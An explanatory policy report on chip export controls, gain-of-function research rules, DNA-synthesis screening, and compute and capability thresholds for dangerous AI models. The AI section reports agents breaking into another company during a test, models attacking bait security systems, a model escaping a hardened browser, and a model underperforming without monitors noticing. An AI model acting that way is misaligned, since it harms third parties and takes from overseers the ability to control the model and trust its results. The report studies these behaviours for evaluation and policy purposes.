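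The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to a "significant" amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million on the same performance scale, or about 750 H200s. At 40% of their maximum speed, that many chips would take around 230 days to complete the 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run described earlier. Data centres that share work as a single system are counted together. A Chinese company might still serve its users from several unconnected data centres, each below the limit.

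The rule covers uses that change after a sale. If a data centre starts renting restricted amounts of computing power to Chinese companies years after it bought the chips, the change of use needs a licence. According to WilmerHale's lawyers, the exporter is presumed to know of a violation if the data centre can't or won't say who its customers are. The rule also exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users, based purely on their use. The same chips could train a frontier model, so the exemption will work only if someone can check how customers use them.

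The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's lawyers note that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation, and Congress has not passed the bill. BIS also now maintains that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will surprise many companies, because the 2023 rule did not expressly mention computing services.

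In December 2026 the main American rules were:

| Transaction | Rule |
|---|---|
| H200 or similar chip from the United States to China | Licence, considered case by case under the January conditions |
| More powerful chips to China, including Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company elsewhere | Licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
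| Chips for a data centre renting more than the limit to such companies | Licence, considered case by case; existing services have until 17 February 2027 to get one |
| Advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Licence, unless the recipient has its headquarters or parent company in the United States and the supplier reports the sales |
| Model weights | No specific control, since BIS has formally withdrawn the one in the diffusion rule |

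### How many chips reach China anyway?

Prosecutions give only a minimum estimate of chip smuggling, because they include only the smugglers who were caught. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which would be roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

Researchers can try to infer the total from scattered evidence. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Smuggling was probably substantial, but the range is too wide to show whether enforcement is improving.

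SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, gives a higher figure. It says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which doesn't give the method. If each chip uses 1.4 to 2 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, this would be about 750,000 to 1.1 million chips. The total may cover several years, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the think tank's estimate for 2024.

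Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China, which also suggests smuggling. But import figures don't distinguish chips smuggled on to China from chips that stayed in local data centres and served Chinese customers remotely. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that remote access supplied 24% of China's AI computing power. If the new rule ends most of that access, smuggling could become more profitable.

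### Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

Epoch AI, a research institute, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. It combined the results of many tests into one scale, then measured how long Chinese developers took to match each American score. Stanford University's AI Index reported that in users' blind comparisons of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The two results are compatible because a developer can be months behind and still have a chatbot that users like almost as much.

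Neither measurement shows how much of the gap the controls caused. American developers also have more money, while Chinese developers can learn from published methods and from the outputs of American models. Comparing the best models doesn't show how many people each country's companies can serve, which is where a shortage of chips might appear first.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips in about two months. Nvidia had designed the H800, a version of the H100, to comply with the first threshold. The training run is therefore better evidence that the threshold was badly drawn than that the controls failed, though people often cite it as proof of failure. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that year that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

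### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

Huang has argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. A company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and those sales fund Huawei's next design and give programmers a reason to write software for its chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the H200 sales on similar grounds, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

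One reply is that China wants its own chips whatever the United States does. Its government was subsidising a domestic industry well before 2022, and it restricted imports of the H200 after the United States allowed them. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped shipping (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026).

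Another reply is that demand can't create supply if factories lack equipment. The United States also restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China, and in December 2024 it added restrictions on the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but if he was roughly right, manufacturing capacity limited Huawei's output more than demand did.

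The controls have probably made China try harder to replace foreign chips, though it has not yet replaced them in quantity. Beijing's refusal of the H200 is weaker evidence than either side claims, because it may partly be a response to four years of changing American rules. Several large Chinese internet companies still obtained about 10,000 H200s each in 2026, which suggests that domestic chips were not yet good or plentiful enough for their needs.

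## How is risky research governed when no one means harm?

Officials who license exports try to find out what the buyer wants the goods for. In risky biology research, scientists usually have a known and good reason for altering a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease), such as learning how it spreads or developing a vaccine. Even if their motives are judged correctly, someone else could misuse the published results or steal the pathogen, or it could escape from the laboratory by accident.

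The Biological Weapons Convention does little to govern risky biological research because nearly all of it has a peaceful justification. A government also cannot take back a published method the way it can revoke an export licence. Publication may help every reader, including people unknown to intelligence agencies, turn the research into a weapon faster.

Sometimes researchers don't foresee a dangerous result. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had accidentally made a mouse virus much deadlier while trying to make a contraceptive for mice. If asked beforehand what they intended, they would have described a pest-control project.

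The American government's 2012 definition of dual-use research of concern applies regardless of the researcher's purpose. It covers life-science research that can reasonably be expected to produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply to cause serious and widespread harm.

### The Fink report and the bird flu papers

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make a microbe more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it usable as a weapon. The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves, with advice from a new national board.

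The board's first major test came in late 2011. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both funded by the US government, had altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In December the board advised the two journals involved to leave out the methods. In March 2012 it reviewed revised papers and reversed its advice, voting unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared in full. The Dutch government had meanwhile made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his manuscript abroad.

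By then the board could affect only publication. The viruses already existed, and many scientists knew roughly how the teams had made them. Later American rules therefore moved the decision to when a government agency considers funding the research.

The dispute over whether the work was worth doing continues. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded it, argued in 2012 that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature than in a laboratory, and that learning about the threat before it emerged justified some risk. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replies that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits before the experiments. He adds in *The Fauci factor* that the next pandemic came from a coronavirus, which the flu work had not helped predict. His first point is stronger, because knowing which changes to watch for in bird flu could be valuable even if a different virus struck first.

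The risks would also have been hard to weigh. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that such flu research would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did it. Fouchier calculated that his own laboratory would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. A review panel balancing benefits against risks could justify almost any decision with one or the other of these figures.

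### The American rules from 2012 to 2026

In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for certain gain-of-function experiments, which give an organism a new or stronger property. The pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, when a panel at the health department began reviewing the riskiest proposals.

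| Rule | What it covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Policies of 2012 and 2014 | Seven kinds of result with 15 listed pathogens and toxins | Review and a plan to reduce the risk |
| Pause of 2014–17 | Certain experiments with influenza and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS | No new federal funding |
| Framework of 2017 | Pathogens made more able to cause a pandemic | Review by a health department panel before funding |
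| Policy of 2024, due to start in May 2025 | A longer list of pathogens, plus any with enhanced pandemic potential | Two levels of review |
| Policy of July 2026 | Seven kinds of result with any harmful biological agent | Ban on federal funding, with review of borderline cases |

The 2024 policy was meant to merge the earlier ones. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order also called for a strategy on research that receives no federal funding, which previous policies had not covered.

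The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven results, if it could also do significant harm to society. Wain-Hobson notes with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the seven go back to the Fink committee's list. The exceptions are making a population more susceptible to a pathogen and re-creating an extinct one. The policy also bans creating mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural life. It does not restrict purely computational research unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part.

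The main change is that the U.S. government now refuses to fund high-risk life sciences experiments instead of reviewing them. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the agency's director calls this the first explicit prohibition and justifies it by the danger to American lives.

The new system still seemed incomplete in December 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects paused under the executive order will stay paused until the government has set up a review body and the agencies have published guidance. The review body was due by 18 October and the guidance by 17 November, but there was no public sign of either by early December. The policy gives agencies 120 days to publish the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, which would move that deadline to mid-January 2027.

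### A hypothetical proposal

Suppose a university team wants NIH to fund a study of why a farm-animal virus spreads faster in some herds than in others. One experiment would compare altered versions of the virus, one of which might spread better than the natural strain.

Under the July policy, the lead scientist makes the first decision, stating in writing whether the experiment is banned, potentially banned, or neither. It is banned if the risk of a listed result is "substantial", and potentially banned if experts would expect the result with "a non-trivial likelihood". The policy gives no percentages, so she can't tell from the text which description fits a 10% chance. She must also consider how bad the result could be. The policy's examples of significant harm include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product.

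The researcher decides that the experiment is potentially banned. Before applying, she and a university committee of at least five qualified people with no stake in the project write a first analysis of its risks and benefits. Another university official certifies that the application is accurate.

If NIH is interested, the team has to write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. The plan can restrict who enters the laboratory and how the team shares its findings, but above all it has to change the experiment so that the banned result won't occur. The team might compare natural strains instead of altered viruses.

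The plan goes to a single national review body, whose members are to include specialists in microbiology, medicine, ethics, law enforcement and national security. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days, or 30 if the work is urgent for national security. NIH then either funds the revised project, with the changes as binding terms, or turns it down. It must reject any experiment it concludes is covered by the ban, regardless of scientific merit.

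The university checks a funded project at least once a year. If the virus unexpectedly turns out to spread more easily, the team must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A scientist who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not require the government to show that she meant to break the rules, so she can lose funding even for an honest mistake.

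### Horsepox and the sale of DNA

A funder's review doesn't cover researchers who need no grant. In 2017 it emerged that a team at the University of Alberta had re-created horsepox, a relative of smallpox that was thought to be extinct and is not known to harm people. The team was working with an American drug company on a safer smallpox vaccine. It had no sample of the virus and instead assembled it from pieces of DNA bought from a commercial supplier in Germany.

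Many biologists took the news as confirmation that locking up the last samples of an eradicated virus no longer guarantees that nobody else can get it. The smallpox virus is officially held in only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, but its genetic sequence is public, so someone could try to recreate it from DNA made to order. The companies that make such DNA can therefore stop some dangerous projects that no grant committee will see.

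Most large suppliers already check both the sequence and the customer. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes the process from inside one such company. The supplier compares each order with databases of pathogens and toxins. If part of it matches, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. A match alone is weak evidence of harmful intent, because most people who order part of a dangerous pathogen's DNA are studying the disease. Screening is meant to catch buyers who have no such explanation, so the horsepox team, a known group at a respected university with a medical purpose, would probably have passed both checks.

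Companies have voluntarily screened DNA orders since 2009, when several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) proposed official guidance, also voluntary. Gammack complains that a company that skips the checks can take business from one that does them. In October 2025, researchers reported a gap in screening software, which the software's makers had begun to fix before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

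### Is screening compulsory?

Screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids is only partly compulsory in the United States. Under a 2024 framework, scientists with federal life-science grants had to buy from suppliers that followed its screening rules, as Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* explains. An executive order in May 2025 called for a tougher framework within 90 days, and the White House issued that framework on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

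According to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, DNA suppliers used to declare their own compliance, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will now test both the suppliers and their screening systems. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years and report suspicious orders that they can't resolve. The rules also cover benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, which must refuse any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised. A scientist who buys from an unapproved supplier can lose funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

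The new US rules on synthetic DNA don't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, or suppliers that sell only to them. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks the rules will still make misuse harder and hopes that suppliers will now screen all their customers, according to a Chinese report on scientists' reactions (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford doubts that NIST will get enough money to do its part in time.

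Only Congress can extend the duty to every seller. Bills in both chambers would do so, but neither had passed when the November policy came out. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for such a law.

The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, but the draft will not be binding until the European Parliament and the member governments adopt it. Britain's screening guidance for suppliers and buyers, published in October 2024, is voluntary.

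National rules are of limited use when a Canadian laboratory can order from a German company. About 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American purchasing rules to spread screening abroad because foreign suppliers will want to keep American customers. That could work for companies that sell to American universities, but it gives the others no reason to change.

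### Vague categories

Lipsitch has argued for stricter oversight for years, but he thinks the July policy could turn out too lax or too strict. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, also quotes the biosecurity specialist Gigi Gronvall, who believes the policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

The text gives grounds for concern because some of its provisions conflict. A footnote says reviewers should weigh the value of research that leads to new medicines against the possible harm, but the ban makes no exception for valuable research. One passage permits potentially banned work after review, but the definition of the risk-reduction plan says the plan must not be a way to let such work go ahead.

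Supporters of the policy reply that any list of pathogens is incomplete. Horsepox, for example, was not among the 15 agents in the 2012 policy. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the health department's summary, also claims that one standard is clearer than several overlapping ones. But the government didn't have to choose between a list and a general test. The Chemical Weapons Convention has both, and under a similar policy for biology, most scientists could quickly see that they had nothing to report.

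### Scientists who assess themselves

The lead scientist is the first to judge whether her work is dangerous, and her colleagues are the second. Fink's committee accepted this because few outsiders understand an experiment as well as the people proposing it, but those people want the grant and so have an incentive to say the work isn't dangerous.

Under the 2017 framework, the funding agency decided which proposals to send to the health department's panel. The panel saw only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them, according to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the policy. That could mean few proposals were dangerous or that the agency referred too few. Reason argues that it referred too few, and that the panel should have reviewed coronavirus experiments that NIH funded in Wuhan. NIH officials have maintained that those experiments didn't meet the definition.

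The July policy addresses this objection with audits and penalties. The review body may check up to 25% of the "no" answers each year, so a wrong answer would have at most a one in four chance of being checked, and it would be caught only if the auditors disagreed with it. Severe penalties may push cautious scientists to report harmless work or to choose another subject.

Others want to take the decision away from the funders. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed a separate oversight authority, and the *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would set up a Life Sciences Research Security Board. The new review body is less independent than either proposed body would be, because the funding agencies establish it and government officials will sit on it.

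### Lost vaccines and lost warnings

Infectious-disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the ban could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. ASPR replies that the policy does not prohibit vaccines, medicines or basic research.

The executive order's pause is the best evidence so far, and it favours the critics. Huxiu reports that the government halted 40 projects in 2025 and that about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance because they need to know how long a new medicine will keep working, and "resistance" is one of the listed results. Some of the halted projects were antibody studies not directly connected to a pathogen. If the new review body clears most of the 40 quickly, the harm will have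 been a delay of a year or two, though the count doesn't show how many scientists never applied.

### Research that moves elsewhere

The ban applies only to federal funding. Universities that receive it must also report privately funded research of the same kind, but companies that receive none are only encouraged to follow the rules. According to the policy, stopping all such research would require a new law. The government won't fund life-science research in countries of concern, and it will fund such research in other foreign countries only if local oversight meets American standards.

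American money gives the US government some influence over foreign laboratories, as Fouchier's experiments in Rotterdam show. The government would have had no such influence over the horsepox project, which a Canadian university and a private company carried out without American money. The ban is too recent for anyone to know whether scientists will move their work to other funders. Those who do will no longer have to file reports with American agencies, which would then know less about the experiments that worry them most.

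## When does a general-purpose AI model count as dangerous?

A funder can refuse a risky biology experiment because the proposal describes what the scientists plan to make. The developer of a general-purpose AI model has no such description, because it trains one model for thousands of uses and learns afterwards, by testing, whether the model can also help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Governments and developers have therefore had to decide whether extra safeguards should depend on the model's size, its measured abilities, or what people do with it.

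### The developer, the user and the system

The developer's purpose is usually commercial and easy to establish. A company that trains a model to write software, for example, wants to sell it to programmers. Knowing this purpose tells us little about the danger, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

The user's purpose can change with every request. A hospital's security staff and a gang planning to extort money from it might ask a model the same question about the hospital's patient-records software. As with orders for synthetic DNA, the best evidence of purpose is often who is asking and in what context.

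A model can also act in ways that neither the developer nor the user asked for. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Developers can measure such a tendency whether or not it is an intention in the human sense. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems within reach as bait. With its usual safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, never did. In a similar evaluation by Anthropic (2026), its Claude Opus 5.5 model tried to cross a boundary in 1.5% of cases, none of them serious.

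Rules that don't distinguish between these three things will use the wrong remedy. Vetting users does not stop an agent from attacking a stranger's computer while doing legitimate work for a vetted hospital. A model that never exceeds its instructions would be safer for the hospital but more useful to the gang. OpenAI plans separately for malicious users and for unauthorised actions by the model, and notes that the second danger exists even before release, when only its staff use the model.

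### Four legal triggers

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), issued in October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block users' access to those abilities.

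Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the government about their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences, until officials could write a better technical test. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and report its energy use.

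California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, New York counts the developer's later fine-tuning toward the total and places the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. These companies must register with the state and publish a safety framework. They must also summarise, every three months, their assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

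New York's AI safety law defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The causes it lists include expert-level help with weapons, crimes a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law therefore covers both misuse and unrequested behaviour. It exempts companies' incident reports from the state's public records rules, so the public will not see them.

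| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Dangerous abilities, with 10²⁶ FLOP as an interim test | Report training plans, security and test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Presumption above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | Duties in force since August 2025 |
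| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a safety framework and model reports, report critical incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

New York's deadline starts when a developer establishes, or has reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another competent authority within 24 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law starting in 2027 that also requires independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

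A regulator enforcing these rules does not have to prove that the developer or a user meant harm. The chemical weapons treaty bans holding a chemical for a prohibited purpose, while these laws apply to a type of model whatever its purpose. Governments can justify this because the duties are fairly light. A company that trains a harmless model above the threshold has to test it and write reports, but can still sell it. California's law is less than a year old and New York's hasn't taken effect, so there is little evidence of whether the reports help prevent harm.

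### Why the laws count computing power

The training run in the earlier example, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, is below both the European and the American thresholds. By the same rule of thumb, training a model with 300 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above only the European threshold. Training one with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above both.

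Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, gives the case for a trigger based on training compute. Regulating by ability would be more direct, but people often discover a model's abilities only after training or even after release, while a developer can estimate compute before training starts. A high threshold also spares small companies and most universities, because only a few companies can afford the largest runs.

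However, the relationship between training compute and danger changes over time. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which puts it above the European threshold, although a model released in 2023 is now far from the frontier. Better training methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so the same threshold can include weak older models and exclude stronger new ones. It can also exclude dangerous specialised models. A small model trained on viral genomes could be more useful to a weapon-maker than a huge one trained on novels, which is why the 2023 order set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

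The threshold works best as a reason to examine a model more closely. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, pointed out that not all foundation models display dual-use capabilities. Testing is needed to find out which ones do.

American federal policy has since moved towards testing, though only for hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an order that Trump signed in June 2026. The order provides for a classified test of cyber ability to determine which systems are "covered frontier models". The government asks developers of these models for up to 30 days to examine them before wider release, but participation is voluntary. The government has intervened more forcefully at least once, by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

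### What "cannot rule out" means

Developers' own policies use capability thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two, High and Critical. In biology, a High rating means a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could give such help. In February 2026 it took the same approach to cybersecurity for the first time.

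Under a precautionary rating, a model with unclear test results gets strong safeguards until tests show that it doesn't need them. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a developer could release the model with weak safeguards because no one had shown it to be dangerous. Honest users have some requests refused and their work slowed, but the developer doesn't have to wait for someone to demonstrate the harm before adding safeguards.

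A model reaches the Critical cyber level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

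By 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to designate Astra as Critical, the first model it had put at that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better than its predecessor on this version too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the host computer.

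OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, having concluded that its safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. Under the framework, the Critical rating led to restrictions and a delay of several weeks, but not a ban. OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, chose the safeguards and judged them sufficient. It had a commercial reason to release the model, but also reason to fear damage to its reputation if the model caused harm.

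### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop.

Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5.5 as CB-1, according to its summary of the model's system card (safety report), released in September 2026. The company doesn't claim to have proved that the model meets the threshold. Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that Anthropic had "conservatively treated" this way, so it gets matching safeguards, including automated filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic had already reported in its *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out a similar level of help from Claude Opus 4.

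Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2. Experts who tested it found that it struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented research after relying on papers' abstracts, and made scientific mistakes that users without the right expertise missed. It could not replace a scarce specialist. Anthropic still restricted some of its biology research abilities because they could be used for harm as well as good.

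The finding depends heavily on how Anthropic words the threshold. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that an earlier version was about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The revised version asks whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the change matters for a model that speeds up experts without replacing them. In June 2026, the company's system card for *Claude Fable 5* and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, described the CB-2 judgement as "much less clear" than before and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such help might have met the earlier wording, yet Anthropic placed the model below CB-2.

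MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that the risk judgement relies heavily on labour-intensive tests by experts. Experts can notice weaknesses that an automated score would miss, but their work is hard for outsiders to repeat.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Passing a test shows that a model can do the task, but a model that fails may also be able to do it, because the testers may have used the wrong prompt, given it poor tools or stopped too early. A test result is therefore a lower bound on ability, and elicitation aims to raise that bound as close as possible to the model's actual ability.

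A test with few attempts can miss a dangerous capability. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries five times has a 59% chance of seeing no success (0.9⁵), while an attacker who tries 50 times has a 99.5% chance of succeeding at least once. Even after ten failures in ten attempts, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 26%.

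Giving a model more computing time for each attempt can also reveal abilities. In a study published in March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Taking over one simulated company's network required 32 steps. With a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, a model released in 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no extra skill for this.

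Tools and further training also add to what a model can do. A model that can't analyse a long DNA sequence reliably may be able to run a program that can. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune a model on examples of a task its developer left out. The blogger thezvi writes in *Claude Opus 5* that the model of that name is relatively weak in hacking and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. Leaving an ability out makes a model safer in the hands of people who can use it only through Anthropic's service, but a thief with the weights could try to train the ability in.

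A model may also do worse in a test than it could. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without the company's monitors detecting it. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra does this without being told to. But it does mean that a low score is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, even if the monitors detect nothing.

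Even so, a high score does not guarantee a minimum level of real harm. The model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with ExploitBench, or the test may leave out the hardest part of the real task.

### From a test score to a working virus

Test scores are a better guide to danger in hacking than in biology. In April 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of the simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. No staff were defending the network, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. But the model was doing the same kind of work as a real attacker, on the same kind of system.

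In biology, someone has to carry out the model's advice by hand. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much that matters. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models with safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The main goal was to complete three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy.

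Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse, and too few people succeeded in either group to show that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the internet group's success rate. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

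The AI group made more partial progress. More of its members grew cells successfully (69% against 55%), and the group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also combined the tasks in a statistical model, and their best estimate was that the AI group's success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times the other group's, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

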